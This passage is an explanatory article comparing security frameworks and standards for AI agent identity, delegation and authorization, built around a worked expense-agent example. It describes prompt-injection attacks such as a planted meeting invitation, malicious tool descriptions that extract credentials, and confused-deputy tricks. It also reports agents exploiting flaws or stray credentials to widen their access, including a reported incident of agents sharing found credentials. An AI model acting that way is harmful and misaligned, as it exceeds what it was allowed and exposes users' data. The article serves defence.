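# Agent identity as a security category: how the frameworks of industry and security bodies compare

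## What is an AI agent's identity, and why is it a security matter?

An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out with limited human supervision. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. An agent's identity consists of the identifier, credentials and records that let other systems tell which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Companies have long kept such records for their staff and for ordinary programs as part of identity and access management (IAM), the systems and rules that decide who or what may use which resources. Since 2025, standards bodies, industry groups and governments have been working out how far IAM can be applied to agents, and have published risk lists, design principles and draft standards.

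### Alice books a trip

Alice works for a company that runs an expense agent. She asks it to book a trip to Lisbon for a client meeting in March. The agent calls a calendar tool to find her free days. It then passes the dates and a budget to a separate booking agent, which buys a flight and a hotel room. The calendar, the booking agent and the airline have each received a request that Alice did not send herself.

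A request to the calendar has to carry a name, here the expense agent's. Attaching a name to a party is called identification. Anyone can type a name, so the calendar also has to check it, for instance by asking for a signature that only the expense agent can produce. This check is called authentication. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, splits authentication in two when an agent acts for a person. The agent software has to prove that it is the program it claims to be. The person also has to log in, and the system has to capture her intent to hand over particular permissions. The calendar then decides what the authenticated party may do, such as whether this agent may read this diary, for these days, on Alice's behalf. This decision is called authorization.

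Alice delegates when she gives the agent a limited part of her authority. When the expense agent passes part of the job to the booking agent, the result is a delegation chain. Whoever runs the booking agent must then establish whether the request really comes from the company's expense agent, whether Alice asked for a trip, and whether her grant covers spending €900. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, stresses that each boundary needs its own decision, because a valid permission at one does not establish permission at the next. For example, if Alice's diary entry names a client whose merger is still secret, the expense agent may be allowed to read the entry but not to copy it into a booking request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a formal model of these relations, requires every action to be checked against both the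 agent's own identity and the delegated authority it holds at the time of the request. The timing matters because Alice may cancel the trip while the booking agent is still working.

A month later someone in finance asks who bought the ticket. Answering that question from records is called an audit. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Amazon, among others. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists what each log entry should hold: the agent, the person it acted for, the resource and action, the decision and its reason, the version of the policy that applied, and a reference number shared by all the agents working on the same task. Without the shared reference number, the company has one log from the calendar and another from the booking agent, and no sure way to match them.

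### Three ways to run the agent

How much of this the company can do depends on the credentials it gave the agent in the first place.

| How the agent runs | Entry in the calendar's log | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| With Alice's own login | "alice read diary of alice" | Everything Alice can reach, including her mail and files |
| With a shared API key | "key travel-prod read diary of alice" | Whatever the key opens, for any employee |
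| With its own identity and a record that it acts for Alice | "expense-agent, instance 41, for alice, read diary of alice" | Only what both the agent and Alice may reach |

The first set-up takes the least work. Alice gives the agent her password, or runs it on her laptop inside her own session. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for trading one access credential for another, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because whoever receives the request cannot distinguish the agent from the person. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece on government systems, points out that a log may then show that an employee's account opened a system without showing whether the employee did it, an agent did it for her, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If the Lisbon ticket turns out to be a mistake, Alice can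 deny having bought it, and the log can't show whether she did.

Impersonation leaves the agent's name out of the log, but it does not have to give the agent wide access. Jones and colleagues note that a system can limit impersonation in scope or time, even to a single use. A company could therefore give the agent a pass that opens only Alice's diary for ten minutes, and the log would still contain only her name.

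An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has the string can use it. A bearer token has the same weakness, since it is a digital pass that works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. According to NIST, however, a token can carry limits on what it opens, whereas a plain API key tends to open the whole service. In Alice's company, the calendar would give any employee's diary to any program with the travel key. If ten agents share the key, their log entries look alike, and the company cannot shut out one without changing the key for the other nine.

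Jones and colleagues call the third set-up delegation. The agent keeps its own identity, and the token it presents can name two parties, Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, says that the agent can do only what both parties may do, and that the logs show both names. If Alice may approve expenses but the agent may not, the agent cannot approve any, even when it is working for her. This brings the company closer to least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, although booking one trip to Lisbon still needs much less access than Alice and the agent have in common. Thakker makes an exception for agents that work for the business rather than for one person. For example, an agent that sorts support tickets from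 every customer runs under its own identity alone.

A token that names both an agent and the person it acts for still leaves security problems. It may be a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. The worked example that Jones and colleagues give ends with a bearer token that is valid for one minute. Their standard also lets the server that issues tokens decide whether to name both parties. A token that names one person also works poorly when several people read the agent's output. South describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent is authorized to see salary data on the chief's behalf, but it can reveal that data to people in the channel who are not. South knows of no popular protocol for an agent that several people share.

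### Why staff accounts and service accounts fit badly

Companies gave logins to programs long before agents existed. Such a login is called a service account, and security teams group it with API keys and agents as non-human identities, meaning identities held by software rather than people. The expense agent is harder to manage than an ordinary service account, which is manageable largely because a programmer wrote its steps in advance. A payroll export, for example, runs every night, reads two tables and writes one file, so an administrator can look at the code and grant exactly those permissions.

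Zhou and Zhang contrast agents with conventional systems because agents work out their steps while they run. To book a trip to Lisbon, the expense agent might open last year's itinerary to find the hotel, look up train times, or send the dates to an outside price-comparison service, and these actions need different permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. Narrow permissions will stop the agent partway through some trips, while permissions broad enough for every route give it far more access than any one trip requires. Narrow permissions also don't guarantee that the agent stays within them, since NIST's August post warns that an agent pursuing its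 goal may exploit a vulnerability or come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain wider access.

An employee chooses her own steps too. The difference there lies in what the name refers to. Alice is one person, who stays the same person from one day to the next and whom the law can hold responsible. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent has no body to anchor its identity and no legal standing, and that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) can copy them and run many instances at once. They separate four things that people tend to lump together as "the agent":

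- The model is the trained artifact, which the supplier may also run for a hundred other customers.
- The agent proper is the configured deployment, with the company's instructions and the tools it may use.
- The workload is one running process, say the one that started at 9:14 on a particular server.
- The delegated identity is the authority that Alice granted.

Verifying one aspect of an agent's identity provides little information about the others. A workload certificate can confirm which process is connecting, but not what that process will do next. An attacker can change the agent's instructions without changing the model.

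Differences in how long agents run also complicate their identity. An instance may finish Alice's request in seconds, and NIST notes that some of those who deploy such short-lived agents do not realise that their credentials should be equally short-lived. Other agents run for much longer. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's laptop, accounts and benefits over days or weeks, so a token tied to the login session of whoever started it will expire before the work ends. Booth and colleagues also left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends both a persistent identity that lasts for the agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running instance.

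### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, and everything they read goes into the same model as the user's instructions. Alice tells an ordinary travel website what she wants by filling in date fields and clicking a button marked "buy". South observes that such clicks are a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check afterwards. The expense agent has to infer what she has authorized from a sentence, perhaps with a forwarded email thread attached.

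Suppose an outsider sends Alice a meeting invitation for the Lisbon trip, and the description tells any assistant to email the traveller's passport scan to a certain address. The agent opens the invitation because it is in her diary, and the model may follow the instruction as though Alice had typed it. This is called prompt injection, where text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a case in which an attacker uses injected text to make an invoice agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared technical account.

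The confused deputy is an older problem that does not require planted text. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that someone tricks into using that access for a person who lacks it. For example, suppose Bob, an intern, cannot open the chief executive's calendar. He asks the expense agent when the chief executive will next be in Lisbon, so that he can book the same hotel. The agent has rights to every calendar in the company, and the calendar system checks only the agent's rights, not Bob's, so the agent looks up the date and tells him.

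A token with two names handles Bob's case, provided the calendar enforces both sets of rights. It helps much less with the invitation, because there the agent really is acting for Alice. Every check succeeds and the log is accurate, but the attacker can use whatever access she delegated. Thakker concedes that short-lived credentials, and proxies that keep secrets away from the agent, also don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. Identity controls can still keep the delegated authority small, and help investigators trace the damage to one agent and cut it off. They don't solve the rest of the problem. Zhou and Zhang say that text an agent reads may inform a decision, as a hotel's address does, without gaining the power to authorize one, and they count keeping the two apart among the field's basic difficulties.

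### Who publishes the frameworks

Four kinds of organization have addressed these questions. Application-security groups study how software fails. The best known, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has published a list of the ten most serious risks in agent applications, with advice on each. Identity-standards groups write the technical rules for logins and tokens. They include the OpenID Foundation and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token-exchange standard. Vendor coalitions such as the Coalition for Secure AI write design guidance for companies. Among governments, Singapore issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US agency NIST has a project on agent identity.

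Industry and security bodies publish documents that vary in how much they specify. A protocol standard defines the exact fields a token contains, so a programmer can build from it, while risk lists and sets of principles leave implementation to the reader. Otsuka and colleagues graded ten such documents in April 2026 and found that none covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. They rated only one entry production-ready, a pair of related schemes for giving running programs a cryptographic identity, but it does not deal with authorization. They called the OWASP list and NIST's concept paper "directional", meaning sound in concept but without guidance on implementation.

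The Coalition for Secure AI marks its strongest requirements "MUST", but they bind only those who choose to adopt them. Several of its contributors work for companies that sell security products, including IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The OpenID Foundation's white paper credits WorkOS, which sells login software, with supporting the lead author's time. These commercial ties are a reason to check the evidence behind the advice, not to dismiss it.

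NIST's February concept paper consisted largely of questions, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that it drew more than 600 responses. The August post on bad habits followed, and in October Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's newer pages, including the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, use "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order changed the term for federal agencies. The project is planned to end with a practice guide, with example systems that NIST will build in its own laboratories from commercially available technology.

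## Which identity risks have industry and security bodies listed?

Three organizations have published lists of agent identity risks. OWASP has two: one for non-human identities in general, from early 2025, and one for agents, from December 2025. A subgroup of the OpenID Foundation sent its own list to NIST in March 2026. The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on good practice in digital identity, drafted another around the same time. The groups differ on what counts as "identity", so the top risk on one list can be hard to find on another.

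### OWASP on non-human identities

OWASP's top-ten lists started with web applications, and security teams use them to decide what to fix first. The Non-Human Identities (NHI) Top 10 applies the format to logins held by software. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025), an article by a researcher at one of the contributing companies, counts AI agents as non-human identities, so the list covers them like any other program with a credential. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja* (Takeyama), a Japanese translation, keeps OWASP's English titles for the ten entries.

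| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper Offboarding | Nobody removes an identity after an employee leaves, a service closes or a supplier's contract ends |
| 2. Secret Leakage | A key or token ends up where others can read it, such as source code or a chat message |
| 3. Vulnerable Third-Party NHI | An attacker gets in through an outside tool that the company has connected to its systems |
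| 4. Insecure Authentication | Programs log in by weak or outdated methods |
| 5. Overprivileged NHI | An identity has more access than its job needs |
| 6. Insecure Cloud Deployment Configurations | The system that releases software to the cloud holds fixed credentials or accepts tokens without proper checks |
| 7. Long-Lived Secrets | A key or token expires far in the future, or never |
| 8. Environment Isolation | Test and live systems share an identity, so a breach of one opens the other |
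| 9. NHI Reuse | Several applications share one identity |
| 10. Human Use of NHI | People log in by hand with a program's identity |

Contributors from five security companies (Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca) ranked the entries. According to Skverer, they reviewed breach data and industry reports, drew on their own experience, and judged each risk on four criteria:

- **Exploitability** is how easily an attacker could use the weakness, assuming that the organization already has it and that the attacker has the necessary skill.
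- **Impact** is the worst damage that could follow.
- **Prevalence** is how common the weakness is, leaving aside any protection already in place.
- **Detectability** is how hard an organization with ordinary monitoring would find it to notice the weakness.

With these assumptions, the ranking measures how bad an unattended weakness can get, not how likely a particular company is to suffer a breach. A company whose keys all expire within an hour can ignore where entry 7 ranks.

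Improper offboarding ranked first. According to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), over 50% of organizations have no formal process for removing non-human identities, which would explain a high score for prevalence. The raters had a commercial interest in the subject, though. Orca Security writes that OWASP asked it and several other vendors for help. These vendors see many breaches, but they also sell products meant to prevent them.

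The incidents that OWASP pointed to did not involve agents. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, names breaches at Okta (2023), Microsoft (2024) and the Internet Archive (2024), in which attackers used ordinary service credentials. These breaches are relevant to an agent's API key, which leaks in the same ways as any other, but less relevant to a program that chooses its own steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* argues that the persistent failure is governing non-human identities with models designed for human users.

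The list also has a gap that matters a good deal for agents. Entry 10 covers people who log in with a program's identity, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) links to elevated privileges. No entry covers the reverse case, in which Alice's expense agent runs on her login. The list doesn't apply there because the company never created a non-human identity for the agent.

### OWASP on agents

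John Sotiropoulos, Keren Katz of the security company Tenable, and Ron Del Rosario led the work on the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with Sotiropoulos as chair. OWASP (2025) reports more than 100 contributors and more than a year of research and review. A board of outside experts, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, evaluated the list.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say they designed the entries in response to incidents. Their launch post and OWASP's press release describe the review process at length, but neither gives a scoring method like the four criteria of the NHI list. The order probably reflects the contributors' judgement about which risks matter most, so I would not read much into the difference between third and fourth place.

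The first entry is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal. Tool misuse is second, and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is third. The remaining entries are supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI03. For that entry, they write only that leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The security firm Zealynx gives its own examples, including a June 2025 flaw in the connector between AI models and the work-management service Asana. The flaw could expose one customer's data to another. It fits the entry, although software had flaws of this kind long before agents.

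Zealynx summarizes ASI03 as the case where agents use, share or escalate identities and privileges without proper governance. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* and the access-software company Teleport describe the patterns of abuse behind it, which could look like this in Alice's company:

- **Inheritance without limits.** The expense agent passes its full credentials to the booking agent, which needed only permission to buy one flight.
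- **Leftover credentials.** The expense agent keeps a credential from the finance chief's session and uses it an hour later to answer Bob, the intern.
- **A confused deputy between agents.** Bob cannot ask the payment agent for a refund, but he can ask the expense agent, and the payment agent trusts whatever the expense agent sends.
- **Invented identities.** An attacker registers an agent under the name "Admin Helper", and other agents obey it because of the name.

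As the last pattern shows, OWASP uses the word identity here to cover the name and role that other agents see, as well as keys and tokens.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of threats that the project updated to match the top ten, adds two mechanisms. An agent can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service token without anyone deciding to grant them. It can also combine tools to get around the restrictions on each one, for example by fetching sensitive data through one service and placing it in a reply that the wrong person can read. Better credentials alone will not stop this leak, because both tools may have checked the agent's permissions correctly. OWASP also observes that non-human identities may lack the session-based oversight that companies apply to people who log in.

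To mitigate these patterns, Teleport lists a unique identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, separate sessions with the cached context wiped between tasks, and fresh authorization whenever an agent needs more privilege. PointGuard AI adds a signed record of what a token is for, so that a system can reject the token if someone presents it later or for another purpose.

ASI03 overlaps with the two entries above it, but the planted invitation falls under those two and not under ASI03. The outsider's text changed the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent then used a legitimate mail tool to send away Alice's passport scan (ASI02). The agent had Alice's real permission to use that tool, so nothing had gone wrong with its identity. If the text had led the agent to use the finance chief's leftover credential, the case would also fall under ASI03.

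Identity controls still appear in all three. Descope, a company that sells login software, quotes OWASP's advice on goal hijack as "Minimize impact by enforcing least privilege". For tool misuse, it cites OWASP's advice to use temporary credentials that expire immediately after use. Descope finds at least one identity-related mitigation for every entry and concludes that all roads lead to identity. The advice on goal hijack supports a smaller claim, since it aims only to minimize impact. Astrix Security's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* similarly says that three of the top four entries revolve around identities, tools and delegated trust, a category broad enough to cover most of what an agent does.

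Zealynx draws the boundaries more carefully. It says identity risk overlaps with tool misuse where a tool has too much privilege, and with supply-chain risk where a connector takes on the identity of whoever installed it, but that the fixes sit in different layers. For example, a developer might install a calendar connector that runs with all her access. Checking that the connector comes from a trustworthy source is a supply-chain measure, while giving it its own narrow identity is an identity measure that helps even if the source check fails.

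### The OpenID Foundation's threats

OWASP treats a borrowed user session as one of several routes to excessive privilege. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes people giving agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies as the most pressing threat, though it does not score or rank the threats it lists. The response comes from a threat-modelling subgroup, which examines systems from an attacker's position to find out what could go wrong. Its members include practitioners from technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, as well as independent researchers.

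The subgroup's evidence is what its members have seen at work. Members report that private equity firms have AI assistants that read email and shared files under a partner's login while researching a merger, and that insurance companies have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the records attribute the work to a person. The subgroup names no firms and gives no counts, so the examples show that the practice exists in sensitive settings, but not how common it is.

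A second group of threats comes from tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. It describes each tool in writing, and the model reads the description to decide when to use the tool. Whoever controls the server can therefore use a description to tell the model to ask for a password it doesn't need. The subgroup cites demonstrations in which Invariant Labs, a security company, extracted login keys and configuration files from two popular AI applications, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Whoever controls the server can also keep the descriptions harmless until people trust it, then change them.

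If Alice's request passes along a chain of agents, from her expense agent to a booking agent to an outside payment agent, the airline may see only the payment agent's name. The subgroup calls this delegation chain opacity. It also warns of privilege accumulation. If one agent can read email and another can move money, a program that can impersonate both gains both abilities.

The subgroup divides an agent's identity more finely than most. It separates the code, the running instance, the context (the instructions and settings that shape behaviour), the credential holder and the subject on whose behalf the agent acts. For example, two copies of Alice's expense agent might run the same model and code but differ in context, with only one instructed to refuse any booking over €1,000. The subgroup points out that existing identity frameworks cannot represent this difference, so an attacker could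 reuse a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context.

Some of its entries are only loosely identity risks. One is an attacker's input that sends the agent into an endless loop of tool calls, which involves identity because it can lock out the person whose login the agent is using. Another is a model that deceives its users without outside interference, and identity controls can only limit and record what it does.

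The subgroup says its method adapts two established catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers' techniques, grouped by purpose, such as stealing credentials. The subgroup recommends SAFE-MCP, a version of ATT&CK for the Model Context Protocol with more than 80 techniques in 14 groups, but considers it incomplete. It says its members have catalogued more than twenty ways of obtaining credentials, compared with six in SAFE-MCP, and refers readers to an appendix. The appendix lists twelve threats of all kinds, three of them under credential theft, and is labelled as not exhaustive, so an outside reader can't check the figure of more than twenty.

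The other catalogue is OWASP's. The subgroup recommends OWASP's list for applications built on large language models, not its newer list for agents. The 2025 edition of the recommended list, reproduced in slides by Sotiropoulos on NIST's website, has no entry devoted to identity. The closest entry is "excessive agency", meaning that an application can do more than it should.

### Kantara's Risk Universe

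A risk universe is the full set of risks that concern a topic, from which an organization picks the ones it will manage. *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (Fiske, 2026) describes how a Kantara discussion group compiled one for digital identity. The group's chair, John Fiske, researched and proposed the main risks, and the group reviewed them weekly until it reached a consensus. Version 1.0, dated April 2026, is still marked as a draft for the group's approval.

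The group left out scores and mitigations because it thinks each organization should do its own scoring. A security team can use the result as a checklist to find risks it had overlooked, but not to decide which risk to fix first, which is the main use of an OWASP list.

The risk universe initially dealt with people. It starts from the verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about its holder that others can check without asking the issuer each time. For example, a state issues a digital driving licence, a driver holds it on her phone, and a car-hire firm verifies it. Three of the five domains cover risks from the actions of the issuer, the holder and the verifier. The other two apply to the whole system. One covers inadequate governance, accountability and oversight, and the other covers systemic risks. Within each domain, the group lists risks at up to three levels of detail.

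Kantara had meant to extend this framework to agents, but it found the problems too different and wrote a separate, overlapping risk universe for agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, a November 2026 report on a webinar with Fiske. A driver is one person who exists before her licence is issued, whereas an agent may be one of a thousand short-lived copies and can be created with no standard process for issuing it a credential. Fiske's report adds that an agent's model, memory, tools and access rights may change while it is in use, and that permissions for very short tasks must be granted and revoked faster than company systems may be able to manage.

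The agent version keeps the five domains and adds a second dimension for whom each risk concerns: the company that deploys the agent, the company that builds it, the supplier of the model, the person or body whose goals the agent serves, the user, or the outside parties it deals with. Alice's employer, for instance, deploys the expense agent, and the airline is an outside party. The group also put more emphasis on recording who owns each decision and tracing who authorized it.

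Four of the risks that Biometric Update reports need some explanation:

- **An orphaned identity** remains after the agent has gone. The company shuts down the expense agent, but its account in the calendar system still exists.
- **A dormant credential** still works although nobody uses it. An attacker who finds it can log in, and there may be no regular user to notice.
- **Identity drift** occurs when an agent's capabilities change but its trust level and permissions do not. The company approved the expense agent when it could only read diaries. A year later it has a stronger model and a payment tool, and it still operates under the original approval.
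- **An agent posing as a human** misrepresents itself to a person, a service or another agent. Fiske called this one of the biggest risks.

Identity drift is the most distinctive of these, because every credential involved may be valid, current and correctly issued. In an ordinary access review, reviewers check whether the holder still needs its permissions. To catch drift, they would also have to check whether the holder is still what the company approved.

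Fiske cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that such risks are already emerging. According to Biometric Update, the agents found working credentials and shared them with one another, which is closer to credential theft than to passing as human.

### An agent whose owner has left

Dana, an engineer, set up her company's expense agent two years ago. She created an API key with no expiry date and saved it in the agent's settings. In June she leaves the company, and IT closes her account the same afternoon. The agent keeps booking trips because it uses the key, not her account, and no one at the company is now responsible for it.

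| List | Where the case belongs | How directly it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, non-human identities | Improper Offboarding (1) and Long-Lived Secrets (7) | Both the departure and the key have an entry |
| OWASP, agents | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Through the mitigations only |
| OpenID Foundation | Revocability and lifecycle management, a section on controls | The text mentions an owner who leaves, but the threat appendix does not |
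| Kantara | Governance, accountability and oversight | By inference from the domain's subject |
| OWASP, language-model applications (2025) | None | Excessive agency applies only if the agent can do too much |

The older OWASP list, though not written specifically for agents, has the clearest answer, but it fits this case imperfectly. The Hacker News explains the danger of poor offboarding in terms of identities that remain active after nobody needs them, whereas employees still need the expense agent every day. A team searching for unused accounts will miss it, and a team that finds it shouldn't simply delete it, because it needs a new owner and a new key.

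ASI03 is relevant to the case through its preventive measures. Teleport's list of mitigations includes using short-lived credentials, removing stale permissions and properly managing an agent's credentials over their lifetime, and any of these could have exposed the problem. None of the abuse patterns describes the case, because nobody has abused anything yet. The tenth entry, rogue agents, doesn't apply either. Astrix Security describes rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that diverge from their intended behaviour, and Dana's agent does what she built it to do.

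The OpenID subgroup says that when an agent's owner leaves, the company must be able to revoke the agent's identity at once, without affecting the human account or other agents. It also warns that an agent may keep working permissions after its task is complete. The nearest item in its appendix is "credential persistence", in which a user adds a secret that is hard to delete and the agent later uses it for something unintended. That item covers the secret but not the missing owner, so a checklist built only from the appendix would miss the owner's departure.

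Kantara's terms are easy to misapply to Dana's agent. Kantara calls an identity orphaned when it remains after its agent is gone, but Dana's agent is still running and has lost its owner. The key isn't dormant either, because the agent uses it daily. The case fits best under governance and accountability, since the group emphasizes who owns an agent's decisions. Identity drift could follow if a colleague later upgrades the agent and no owner reviews its permissions.

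The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* uses "orphaned" differently, for applications that staff set up for a task and then forgot. Two teams could therefore both report having no orphaned agents after searching for different things.

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so it does not cover an agent that merely lacks an owner. It applies once someone logs in with Dana's stolen key, and by then the company has no obvious person to ask whether the bookings are genuine.

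## Which technical standards let an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

To replace the API key in Dana's expense agent, her company needs a way to prove which program is calling and whose authority it carries. Standards for both existed before agents became common. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines those standards into one design for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that can still change. Under this design, an expense agent receives an identity when it starts, obtains a grant from its user, and exchanges that grant for a new token when it needs to call another service.

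### An identity for the running program

Suppose the expense agent starts on a cloud server at 9:14. It has no password yet, and a password in its settings file would recreate the problem that Dana left behind. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open specifications for giving a program an identity without a stored secret. SPIRE is the open-source software that puts SPIFFE into practice. It works in five steps:

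1. An administrator enters a rule in the SPIRE server. For example, a program that runs from the company's expense-agent image (a packaged copy of the software) under the account "travel" gets the name `spiffe://company.example/expense-agent`.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it runs on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed. SPIRE calls this helper an agent too, although it involves no AI.
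3. The expense agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting any credential.
4. The helper asks the operating system and the hosting platform which program is calling, from which image and under which account.
5. If the answers match the rule, the expense agent receives an identity document and a matching private key. The document expires after an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before then.

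A thief who copies the document and the key at 9:30 can use them until 10:14 at the latest, whereas Dana's API key never expires. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking credentials one by one. Short lifetimes help less when an agent's owner has left, because the agent gets a fresh document every hour as long as the rule stays in the server.

SPIRE does not check the agent's instructions, so the gap that the OpenID Foundation's subgroup described remains. Kasselman and colleagues allow a company to examine the agent's configuration before issuing a credential, but they do not require any particular evidence. They also say the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. Ordinary code around the model holds the key and signs the requests, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal the key. The instruction can still make the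 model request a harmful action, and the code may sign that request.

A common way for the calendar to check the identity document is mutual TLS, in which both programs present certificates while they set up an encrypted connection. But many companies put a gateway in front of their services, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the calendar receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. SPIFFE also has a document that is sent inside the request and can pass through the gateway, but it is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can present it as their own.

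An IETF working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is drafting a method that works through the gateway and makes stolen tokens harder to use. The expense agent sends a Workload Identity Token, which ties its name to a public key, and a Workload Proof Token, which it signs with the private key. The proof contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token. Someone who finds both tokens in a log cannot sign a new proof but might resend the old one, so the calendar has to check the recipient, the expiry time and whether it has seen the number before. WIMSE is also drafting a method in which the agent signs parts of the request, so that a program in between cannot change them unnoticed.

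Neither SPIFFE nor WIMSE specifies whether the running copies of an agent share one identity. IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026) defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly in several instances. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent. The company therefore has to decide whether all running copies use the name "expense-agent" or each copy, such as instance 41, gets its own.

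### Alice's permission

The calendar can now identify the expense agent as the caller, but it can't verify that Alice agreed to the request. OAuth is the usual way to show her consent. It lets a person give a program limited access to her data without giving it her password. Model Context Protocol (2026), the current revision of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1. OAuth 2.1 combines OAuth 2.0 and later security advice in one text, and was still an IETF draft when MCP adopted it.

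WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) matches the roles. The calendar's MCP server is the resource server, meaning the service that holds the data. The expense agent is the client. A separate authorization server deals with Alice and issues the tokens. The steps are as follows:

1. The agent calls the calendar without a token. The calendar refuses, and its reply leads the agent to the right authorization server.
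2. The agent identifies itself to that server. MCP recommends a Client ID Metadata Document, a file at a web address that the agent's maker controls. The file lists the agent's name and the addresses to which the server may send Alice back, and the web address serves as the agent's identifier.
3. The agent generates a random secret and opens a login page in Alice's browser. The link contains a hash of the secret (a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the secret), the permission it asks for, such as `diary.read`, and the address of the calendar.
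4. Alice logs in on the authorization server's own page and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
5. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent hands in the code and the original secret and receives an access token.
6. The agent calls the calendar with the token. The calendar checks that the token is still valid and that the server issued it for this calendar.

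The random secret protects against someone who intercepts the one-time code, which is useless without the secret. The check in step 6 protects against a rogue tool. Without that check, if Alice also connected a weather service, its operator could use the token her agent presents there to open her diary. Sage IT's *What OAuth model does MCP use* lists both protections among the requirements of the July revision. It adds that clients must check which authorization server sent the reply in step 5, and that dynamic client registration, the older way for agents to register themselves, is now deprecated.

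Kasselman and colleagues connect this procedure to workload identity by having the agent, in step 5, prove its identity to the authorization server with its short-lived workload credential instead of a fixed password. The resulting token carries the agent's name in a field called `client_id` and Alice's in `sub`, short for subject. An agent that works for the business as a whole skips the steps that involve Alice and uses its own credential to get a token in its own name.

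These rules do not cover every connection. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, made authorization optional and advised against using the procedure for a tool that runs on the agent's own machine and exchanges text with it directly. An agent on Alice's laptop could therefore use local tools without any of the six steps.

Agents also ask for confirmation while they work. Alice may see "Buy this ticket for €640?" in the chat window and click yes. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept the click alone as authorization, because the agent's own software displays the question and reports the answer. They want the authorization server to confirm her approval, for example by sending a request to an app on her phone through the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol. They concede that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task,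 and that solving this may require further standards work.

### From Alice to the expense agent to the booking agent

Suppose Alice's company runs an expense agent, a booking agent, one authorization server, and a travel portal that places orders with airlines. Alice signs in to the expense agent, which receives a token with the permissions she granted. The expense agent should not pass this token to the booking agent, because the token also gives access to her diary, which the booking agent does not need.

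The expense agent gets a new token through token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party it is making the request for, here Alice, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token, here the expense agent itself. The server checks both and issues a token that the booking agent will accept. The booking agent then does its own exchange to get a token for the travel portal.

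Each new token should allow an action only if Alice may take it, the company lets the agent take it for anyone, and the task needs it. This adds the task to the rule from Thakker of KloudStax that an agent may do only what both it and its user may do.

| Set | Permissions |
|---|---|
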